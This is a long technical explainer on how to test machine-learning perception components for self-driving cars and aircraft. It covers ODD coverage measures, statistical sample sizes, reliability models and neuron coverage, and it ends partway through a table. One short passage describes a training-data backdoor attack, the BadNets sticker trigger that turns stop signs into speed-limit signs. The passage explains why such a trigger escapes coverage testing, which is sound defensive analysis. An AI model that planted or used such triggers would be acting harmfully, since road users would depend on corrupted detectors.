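ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for describing the ODD of a self-driving car. It divides the ODD into three main branches: scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). Each branch has more specific attributes. For example, environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity, and weather includes temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

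An attribute such as rainfall is continuous, so testers have to divide it into bands before they can count which conditions they have covered. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification that informed the ISO standard, suggests five bands for rainfall: light (below 2.5 mm per hour), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). It defines day as above 2,000 lux, night as below 1 lux, and anything in between as "low-ambient lighting". BSI withdrew this edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to using the ISO standard.

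The rain bands are optional, so two companies that both report full coverage of rain may have tested different amounts of it. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage, but it does not cover basic test procedures. It also recommends testing outside the ODD to make sure nobody can use the system where it was not designed to work.

### Counting values, pairs and triples

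Suppose the developer of the illustrative pedestrian detector describes every test with eight attributes: lighting, fog, rain, road type, road surface, traffic density, distance to the pedestrian, and dirt on the lens. Each attribute has four values, which for fog might be none, light, moderate and dense. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations of all eight attributes, and a team that staged ten a day would need 18 years to test them all.

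The easiest target is single-value coverage, which requires each value to appear in at least one test. Four well-chosen tests can include all 8 × 4 = 32 values. But those tests might include night only in clear air. Coverage would then be 100% without any test in fog at night, where the illustrative detector misses one pedestrian in five.

Pairwise coverage would require that test. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 448 value pairs. The same calculation works for triples and larger groups. The general measure is called *combinatorial coverage*, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset.

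| Target | Number of targets | Targets in one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Value pairs | 448 | 28 | At least 16 |
| Value triples | 3,584 | 56 | At least 64 |
| Full combinations | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

The word "valid" in the definition excludes combinations that cannot occur, such as a dry road surface in a cloudburst. Someone has to decide which combinations these are, and declaring a difficult one impossible raises the coverage figure just as testing it would.

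Pairwise testing can still miss a failure that needs three values together. Another detector might fail only when it is night, the fog is dense and the lens is dirty. If each of these attributes has two values, there are 12 value pairs, and the following four tests contain all of them.

| Test | Lighting | Fog | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Dense | Dirty |
| 3 | Night | None | Dirty |
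| 4 | Night | Dense | Clean |

The detector passes every test because no test combines night, dense fog and a dirty lens. The gap is larger with eight attributes. A known design with 32 tests contains each of the 448 value pairs exactly twice. But 32 tests can include at most 32 × 56 = 1,792 value triples, so at least half of the 3,584 possible triples are untested.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of software failures. This is encouraging for ordinary software, where a failure may depend on a line of code that checks two or three inputs, but the figure may not apply to a trained network. The paper recommends adding other techniques, such as random sampling, because a fault may depend on more values than the test set combines.

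Testing a combination of conditions once is also weak evidence that the component works under it. The illustrative detector finds 80% of pedestrians in fog at night, so it would probably pass a single test there. How many tests each condition needs is a separate question from coverage.

### Projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a measure that requires more data for more important conditions. Experts give every value a whole-number weight, and the number of images required for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If dense fog has weight 5 and night has weight 4, the dataset needs 20 images of dense fog at night. For combinations of k values, the measure is

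coverage = Σ min(n, w) / Σ w

where n is the number of images that contain a combination, w is the number required, and both sums run over all possible combinations of k values. Because of the minimum, extra images of one combination do not count, so a million sunny images cannot make up for missing fog.

The result depends heavily on k, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer also reports k. Cheng and colleagues give an example with six images and three attributes of three values each, where every value has weight 2. Three of the images share one set of values, two share another, and the last has its own. No value appears in more than one set. Coverage is 15/18, or 83%, for k = 1 and 18/108, or 17%, for k = 2. For k = 3, the formula gives 6/216, or about 3%.

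A coverage figure is even harder to interpret when it mixes different levels of coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulations, combines single-value and pairwise coverage in one weighted score, so good single-value coverage can partly offset missing pairs.

None of these measures accounts for exposure, unless the experts base their weights on it. If the developer tested the illustrative detector on equal numbers of pedestrians in its three conditions, the average miss rate would be 6.9%, compared with 0.36% in operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that results from combinatorial test sets are not valid without statistics about the environment where the system will operate. He proposes adding probabilities to the ODD description so that testers can select cases in proportion to how often they occur.

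This objection is right about the average but matters less when results are reported separately for each condition. The expected miss rate in fog at night is 20% whether fog makes up a third of the test set or a hundredth. A developer who knows the exposures can also reweight the three results to recover the average of 0.36%.

### Situation coverage

Researchers at the University of York proposed situation coverage in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. Testers arrange external conditions, such as lighting, obstacles and the presence of people, in a grid with one dimension for each condition. Each cell is one situation, and coverage is the share of cells that the tests have reached.

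The evidence is mixed on whether situation coverage testing finds more faults than random testing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted seven faults in a simulated car and drove it around generated maps. Maps chosen for situation coverage revealed an average of 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for random maps, a difference the study did not consider practically significant.

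*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) reports a much larger gap for a simulated drone in an underground mine. The experiment compared two test strategies on five faulty versions of the drone's control software, running each version ten times per strategy. One strategy chose situations at random. The other used expert rules to score situations for risk, with high scores for dark and narrow tunnels, and kept only those scoring above 0.7. The risk-based strategy detected the fault in 48 of its 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for random testing.

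This supports concentrating on difficult conditions but is little evidence for covering the whole grid, because the successful strategy skipped the low-risk cells. The faults were also in conventional code rather than machine-learning components. Proma does not report how the unmodified software performed in the high-risk tunnels, so the tunnels, rather than the planted faults, may have caused some of the detected failures.

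#### Camera degradation

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use situation coverage to write requirements instead of tests. They study car cameras whose images get worse through wear, damage or interference.

One method starts from an existing list of thirty noise factors and keeps those that change the brightness or position of pixels. Experts give each factor a few possible states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable, or bad enough to impair object detection. The method then combines the states within each of five groups and removes contradictory combinations, which leaves 72 situations for manufacturing variation, 36 for ageing, 108 for usage, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with the rest of the car. Each situation becomes part of a safety requirement,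 such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away with that combination of camera defects.

This position paper contains no experiment and its expert judgements are illustrative, so it does not show that a detector developed this way would be more reliable. Its five grids contain 252 situations in total. Keeping them separate is understandable, since a single combined grid would contain about 81 million, but it means that no situation combines a scratched lens (usage group) with low illumination (environment group). Fog does not appear at all, and the original list omits irregular problems such as reflections that create ghost objects.

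### Deriving the ODD from data

Experts may not know which combinations of conditions really occur, especially when these depend on something as complex as the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore reconstruct the ODD from records of operation. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one axis for each parameter, such as altitude or speed. Around every point they place a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wider where points lie close together and narrower around isolated points. For a new state x, the method combines their values as follows:

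α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5 and the others are too far away to matter, α(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The state counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The developer uses held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar states. If some examples are known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions that contribute most at those examples until α is low enough at each one.

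Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD was already known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then classified a million new states. More than 99% of the states that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid states, it identified only 59% of the states in the vertical ODD and 46% in the horizontal one. The recorded data did not cover large parts of either ODD.

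A simpler method draws a convex boundary around all the data, but it works badly if the data has a hole in the middle. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, this boundary wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. Their own method accepted 4%, or 0.55% once they gave it examples from the region.

A tester can use such a map to find gaps in the data, but it does not show where the component is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that unsafe conditions remain inside the derived ODD if they are in the records. For example, if a fleet had often driven in fog at night, the ODD would include those conditions, whatever the detector's miss rate. Christensen and colleagues have not tested the method with mislabelled examples. The method also covers only recorded parameters.

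### Attributes nobody listed

According to ISO 34503, no ODD definition in practice covers every attribute of the place where a car will operate. A tester could easily leave out pedestrians' clothing, for example. BSI's 2020 taxonomy includes vulnerable road users as a type of traffic but has no attribute for their clothing, although developers may add their own attributes.

The IIHS study of reflective clothing from January 2025 shows what this omission can hide. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the three cars on low beams in all 24 combinations of four outfits, three levels of road lighting and two crossing directions. Two more conditions used high beams with the dummy in black. Each car had up to three trials per condition, for a total of 167 trials. The table, based on IIHS figures, gives the average speed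 reduction on low beams with no road lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux, in that order.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 82%, 100% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

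The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the CX-5 in 88%. Since the strips made both cars fail regardless of lighting, single-value coverage would find this failure if the tester's list included clothing, with strips as one of the values. The eight attributes in the earlier example do not include clothing, so a developer could test all 65,536 combinations with a dummy in black and miss the failure.

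Kidd and Spivey do not know why the two cars failed, but they suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate segments instead of a person. The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent material, so the result may not apply to real safety clothing. The researchers also warn that manufacturers may design their systems too narrowly around standard test dummies, and recommend varying the dummies' clothing.

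### Coarse cells and wrong labels

A band on the list of conditions can be so broad that performance varies widely within it. BSI's low-ambient lighting band runs from 1 to 2,000 lux, so it includes both 10 lux and 20 lux. With the dummy in black, the CX-5 slowed by 31% at 10 lux and 84% at 20 lux. A tester who tried only 20 lux would record the band as covered and miss the much smaller speed reduction at 10 lux.

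Testers who try only a few examples from a cell assume that the component performs about equally well throughout it. Wiesbrock calls this a uniformity hypothesis and uses it to decide when to stop splitting cells. If the illustrative detector's developer had a single cell for all night driving, the cell's miss rate would be 1.7%, which would hide the 20% rate in fog. Splitting the cell would reveal this, but finer divisions everywhere quickly increase the number of tests needed. With five values instead of four for each of the eight attributes, the number of full combinations rises from 65,536 to 390,625.

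Wrong labels can also make a rare condition look safer than it is. BSI warns that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so a reading from a nearby weather station may not describe the rain around the car. Fog can be patchy too. Suppose a test of the illustrative detector includes 1,000 pedestrians in fog at night and 15,000 on ordinary nights, and 5% of the ordinary-night pedestrians are mislabelled as being in fog. The fog cell then gains 750 easy cases, and its measured miss rate drops from 20% to about 12%. Similar errors can mark a cell as covered when it contains no fog. Checking a sample of labels by eye is most useful for rare cells, because mislabelling a small share of a common condition can greatly change their results.

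### Simulated weather

Dense fog with a pedestrian at the right distance is hard to arrange, so testers often simulate it. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that finds missing combinations of conditions for a detector of cars ahead and synthesises images of them. A synthetic image fills a cell in the table, but it is useful evidence only if real fog would affect the sensor in the same way.

BSI measures fog by its meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. The densest fog in the simulations by Panwar and colleagues has a range of about 50 metres. But BSI notes that visibility is based on human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog's effect on other sensors depends on their wavelength and on droplet size. A simulator could therefore produce accurate camera images for fog with a 50-metre optical range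 and still produce inaccurate lidar readings.

Fog is also difficult to simulate at night, because the standard model mixes the scene with uniform grey light, whereas a car's headlights create a bright, uneven glow in the fog. Testers can check a simulation by running the component on matching real and simulated scenes and comparing the miss rates. It makes sense to report real and simulated coverage separately, at least until testers have made that comparison.

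### Searching for unnamed weak groups

*Slice discovery* can help testers find conditions that nobody has named. It looks for groups of similar examples, or slices, on which a component performs badly, and it needs no condition labels. Typically, a separate pre-trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then groups the images by their embeddings and by the component's errors on them. A person looks at the groups with the most errors and tries to work out what the images in each have in common. If they seem to share reflective strips, the tester can add clothing to the list of conditions, collect new images, and check whether the miss rate is really higher with the strips.

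Methods for finding weak slices have had modest results so far. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created 1,235 test problems with known weak slices. Their method identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people the groups that two algorithms had found and asked them where an object detector was weak. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming hypotheses from the images.

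Slice discovery also needs examples of the failure. If no pedestrian in the test set wears reflective strips, the algorithm has no errors from that condition to group. Slice discovery can add conditions to an expert-written list, but finding no weak slice is poor evidence that none exists.

### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker can create a condition-specific failure. In a backdoor attack, someone who can alter the training data adds examples that combine a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker, with a wrong label. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The attacker can choose almost any pattern, so no list of natural conditions will contain it, and slice discovery cannot find it in a test set without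 the trigger. Shahbeigi and colleagues include malicious attacks among their camera noise factors, with the states "true" and "false", but a test in the "true" state covers only the attack the tester thought of.

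## How much test evidence does each condition need?

The number of tests each condition needs depends on the highest miss rate the system can tolerate, how confident testers want to be that the component's miss rate is below that limit, and whether the tests are independent of one another.

### From a system target to a miss rate

Aircraft designers set limits on how often a dangerous event may happen, then divide each limit among the parts that could cause it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this to a neural network. The example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The derivation has four steps:

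1. An earlier safety assessment allows the sign detector to cause a missing alert in at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The detector receives 12 images of a sign in the time available. Conventional software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system misses the sign only if the detector misses it in 7 or more.
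3. If the images are independent and the detector misses the sign in each with probability p, the probability of missing it in at least 7 is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
4. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

A detector that misses a sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough, but only because the calculation treats the images as independent. The images show the same sign moments apart, so glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. If the detector always found the sign in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

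Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and assumes independence only to set the requirements. Testers have to verify the requirements on realistic image sequences and check the limit per taxi operation as well as the limit per image. Suppose a detector misses signs in 5% of images normally and in 60% of images in low sun, which affects 1% of taxi operations. Its average miss rate of 5.6% easily meets the per-image limit. But even if the images are independent within each condition, the system would miss about two-thirds of the signs in low sun. That is 0.67% of all signs, or 33 times the per-operation limit.

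*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a similar calculation for cars and finds that severe perception misses must be rarer than 10⁻⁴ to match human drivers' rate of severe accidents. It assumes that the chance of a miss does not depend on the car's speed.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the requirement for a pedestrian detector is a miss rate below 0.1%. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of finding n pedestrians in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector exactly at the 0.1% limit would find 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so a perfect score in 100 tests is weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough encounters that a detector at the limit would get through them without a miss only 5% of the time:

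(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 encounters. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), this kind of testing is well established for conventional software, and IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, recommends it.

If testers collect encounters at random, one in a hundred will come from a condition with 1% exposure. The last column shows how many encounters they would need to collect on average.

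| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | Random encounters at 1% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,995,600 |

Finding a bad condition takes much less test evidence than proving that a condition is good. The illustrative detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog at night, so testing it on 14 pedestrians there would give a 96% chance of at least one miss.

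A single miss fails the zero-failure test, so good components will often fail it. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore chooses sample sizes that give a component with a given true error rate at least an 80% chance of passing. A tester can also plan from the start to allow misses, which takes about 4,740 encounters for one miss and about 6,290 for two at the same 0.1% limit.

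Pai calculates the size of the sign detector's test set with a different formula, which limits the gap between the measured and true miss rates. The formula requires 26,393 independent images to keep the gap within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance that the gap is larger. But a representative sample of that size would include only about 264 images of a condition with 1% exposure. For that condition alone, the same formula limits the gap only to 12 percentage points, so a measured miss rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 22%.

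### Why video frames count for less

If a camera records 30 frames of each of 100 pedestrians, the 3,000 frames are not independent tests. A detector that misses a person in one frame because of a dark coat will probably miss the same person in the next. By a statistical formula for clustered samples, n frames with m frames per pedestrian provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. The correlation ρ is 0 if frames of the same pedestrian succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

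The table applies this to 3,000 frames of 100 pedestrians without a single miss. The figures are approximate.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent frames | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Pedestrians needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% | 390 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 1,548 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 2,995 |

The correlation between a detector's errors in successive frames depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) argues that if rain or snow causes the detector to place a car wrongly, the errors can count as independent. If the cause is the car's reflective surface, the error will keep recurring.

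Failures also cluster in conventional software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs usually change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there. Salako and Zhao also point out, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that independence is a more reasonable assumption when demands on the software are rare and both the software and its surroundings reset between them. Pedestrians who cross on different days in different towns are closer to independent tests than successive frames are. But 2,995 pedestrians filmed on one foggy evening share the same fog, street and camera, so they give little information about fog elsewhere.

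A per-frame miss rate can also be the wrong quantity to measure. In the driving simulations reported in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. It therefore makes sense to treat each pedestrian as one encounter and count a miss whenever the detector fails to report the person in time for the car to brake.

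### Why testers cannot do this for every cell

The grid in the previous section had eight attributes with four values each, or 65,536 combinations. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% in every one would take 2,995 encounters per combination, or about 196 million in total. At ten staged encounters a day, that would take almost 54,000 years.

Pairs of values need far fewer tests, because each test contains 28 pairs. In a perfectly balanced design, every pair appears in one test out of 16, so 47,920 tests would provide 2,995 encounters for each of the 448 pairs. Running those tests at ten a day would still take 13 years. Each result would also be an average over the other six attributes.

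Testing many conditions also increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If all 448 pairs had a true miss rate of exactly 0.1%, about 22 of them would pass a test with 95% confidence. To keep the chance of even one pair passing this way below 5%, the tester would need about 9,100 encounters per pair. A team can reduce the testing by allowing a higher miss rate in some conditions, but whether that is acceptable is part of the decision to deploy.

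### Ways to reduce the number of tests

**Targeted collection** means testing where the condition occurs, or staging it. A team that sends its cars out only on foggy nights needs 2,995 encounters instead of 299,500. The smaller number is valid only if the fog the team finds is typical of the fog the cars will meet in service. If the team always drives on one valley road, the result may hold only for that valley's fog, traffic and street lamps. Targeted driving also cannot show how common fog is, so the team has to estimate exposure separately.

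**Importance sampling** makes rare conditions common in a simulation and then corrects for this. Each result receives a weight equal to the condition's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose a simulation of the illustrative detector has 10,000 pedestrians, half of them in fog at night. Each fog result has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The tester would expect about 1,000 misses in fog and 8 elsewhere, and the weighted average is

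(1,000 × 0.02 + 8 × 1.98) / 10,000 ≈ 0.36%

This matches the true average, and the tester also has 5,000 results in fog instead of 100. The weights are right only if the tester knows the real exposures, and the misses are informative only if simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data. Simulating more encounters reduces random error but does not correct errors caused by an unrealistic simulator.

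**Pooling** combines the results from similar conditions. If a tester treats five densities of fog as one condition, 599 encounters in each add up to 2,995. If there are no misses, the pooled results rule out an average miss rate of 0.1% or more, but the results for each density alone rule out only a rate of 0.5% or more. Pooling works only if the miss rates are similar, because all the misses could come from the densest fog. Statisticians can also pool partially, using the data to determine how much the results from other conditions affect each condition's estimate, but the estimate for a condition with few results of its own will still depend heavily on the others.

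**Bayesian priors** let the assessor count evidence from before the test, such as the record of an earlier version. The assessor expresses this evidence as a probability distribution over possible miss rates, then updates it with the test results. Choosing a whole distribution is difficult, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

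For example, an assessor may have confidence θ that the miss rate is no higher than a strict engineering goal ε. The limit to demonstrate is b, which is higher than ε. In the least favourable case, the miss rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above b. After n independent encounters without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

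With a limit of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident in the goal needs only 830 encounters to be 95% confident in the limit. One who starts at 50% needs 3,270, and one who starts at 10% needs 5,710. A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but it is justified only if there is good evidence for it from the same operating condition. An earlier version's average score would be a poor basis for confidence in fog, because retraining can improve the average while making performance in fog worse.

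Salako and Zhao find that a long test record without failures can reduce confidence in a system if the results may be correlated. Such a record could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from an unreliable one whose failures occur in clusters, if testing has not yet reached a cluster. They find that unless an assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, successful tests will eventually lower that confidence.

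All of these calculations depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times, the assessor does not know how many of those failures were dangerous. They show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They also recommend restricting each estimate to one "operational slice", such as dry urban roads by day at 10–15 metres per second with a particular software version.

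### The Liverpool reliability model

All the methods above start from conditions with names. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs into very small cells instead. The team, led from the University of Liverpool, first derives a target for the learned component from hazards to the whole system, as Pai does. Its model then estimates the probability that the component misclassifies the next random input:

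λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the probability of an error in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in that cell. Together, the Opᵢ values form the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The illustrative detector's average miss rate is the same sum over three large cells, with the exposures as the Opᵢ values.

The method has four steps, which Dong and colleagues demonstrate on points in a square that belong to one of two classes.

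1. **Partition the input space.** They measure how close together points of different classes come, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one class. In the example this gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate the operational profile.** They place a smooth bump over each recorded data point and add the bumps together. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's size, gives Opᵢ.
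3. **Estimate the unreliability of each cell.** The data points in a cell determine its correct class. If it has none, the model's own predictions for random inputs decide by majority vote. If it contains both classes, λᵢ is set to 1. Otherwise, λᵢ is the share of random inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong.
4. **Combine the cells.** They add up the products of Opᵢ and λᵢ, and use the variance of the estimates to calculate an upper confidence bound.

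In the example, the estimated error probability is 0.49%, compared with 0.30% if all cells have equal weight. The estimate is higher because the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The reported upper bound, 0.4899%, is only slightly higher than the unrounded estimate. The paper's formula gives this bound only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

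The model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low cell-level error as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test data are representative, both figures estimate the same probability and should be close. The majority vote may explain part of the gap. If the model predicts the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the vote treats that label as correct and the cell appears perfectly reliable. The method could therefore overlook a failure that occurs only in conditions missing from the data.

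Images have far too many possible cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers with a second neural network, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells.

#### Case studies and assumptions

In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects a wave tank containing six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, reduced the detector's estimated error probability. In the other, a real wheeled robot recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. Both studies assess only classification, not whether the detector locates objects correctly,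 reports them in time or tracks them.

They state seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| Correct classes are stable over a small distance, which the data can reveal | New data may contain closer pairs of different classes |
| The dataset represents operation | Developers often balance training data on purpose |
| Each cell has one correct class | A cell may cross a class boundary |
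| The model beats random guessing in every cell | It may be consistently wrong in some regions |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural variation, such as lighting, may be uneven |
| Estimates of Opᵢ and λᵢ are independent | Dong and colleagues call this hard to justify in practice |
| For images, sampling the cells is the main source of uncertainty | The other estimates may also be unreliable |

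The second assumption matters most for fog. Each cell covers only tiny changes to an image, and dense fog changes an image far more, so testing on clear images provides no evidence about the cells that contain foggy ones. A tester could add up the cells for each condition separately, but would still need enough foggy images.

### Mileage and a changing mix of conditions

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is for whole cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. People in the United States were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Substituting this rate for p gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring a death rate this low to within 20% would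 take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time of the report, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, compared fleets with local crash records and reached a less discouraging result. Young estimated that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, but that fleets in Sweden would need 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are rare there.

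Even 275 million miles of driving would provide little evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of those miles were in fog at night, the cars would have driven 2.75 million miles in that condition. Driving that far without a death would rule out only rates of 109 or more deaths per 100 million miles, which is a hundred times the average for human drivers.

The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. When a member of a safety mailing list suggested that one million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this was true only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human-driven fleet.

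The illustrative detector shows what happens when those frequencies change. Suppose its operator moves the cars to a foggy coast, where fog at night accounts for 10% of operation, ordinary night for 15% and clear weather for 75%. The average miss rate becomes

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.15%

This is six times the old average of 0.36%, although the detector has not changed. A bound on the old average no longer applies, however many miles it came from. The three separate miss rates can still be valid, and if they are, the operator needs only the new exposures to calculate the new average.

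They remain valid only if each condition is much the same in the new place. Sea fog may be denser than the fog in the original tests, or pedestrians may wear different clothes. Broadly defined conditions are especially likely to differ. If the tester had recorded all night driving as one condition, its miss rate would have risen from 1.7% before the move to 8.3% after it, because the share of night driving in fog would have grown from one-sixteenth to two-fifths.

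## Does measuring coverage inside a neural network reveal untested conditions?

Testing each condition separately works only for conditions that someone has listed. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of untested conditions inside the network. They record how its neurons, the small calculating units in its layers, respond during testing, and check for responses that no test has produced. The idea comes from structural coverage in ordinary software.

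### What coverage shows about ordinary code

The strictest form of structural coverage in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is required for level A software. Tests must show that each condition can change a decision's outcome on its own. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses the decision "A or B" to show what this adds. Two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, make the decision come out both ways, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B.

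MC/DC catches the mistake because it also requires a test with B alone true. MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, that is at least 37 tests instead of almost 69 billion.

Even MC/DC cannot reveal missing code. If a programmer forgot to implement a requirement, there is no unexecuted line to find.

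Code coverage is uninformative for neural networks because almost any input runs all the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random inputs executed every line of code for each of 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which the tester rescales to between 0 and 1 within each layer. A test covers a neuron if the rescaled activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test covers.

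The table shows invented activations for four neurons of the illustrative pedestrian detector, with one image from each condition.

| Neuron (illustrative) | Clear | Ordinary night | Fog at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
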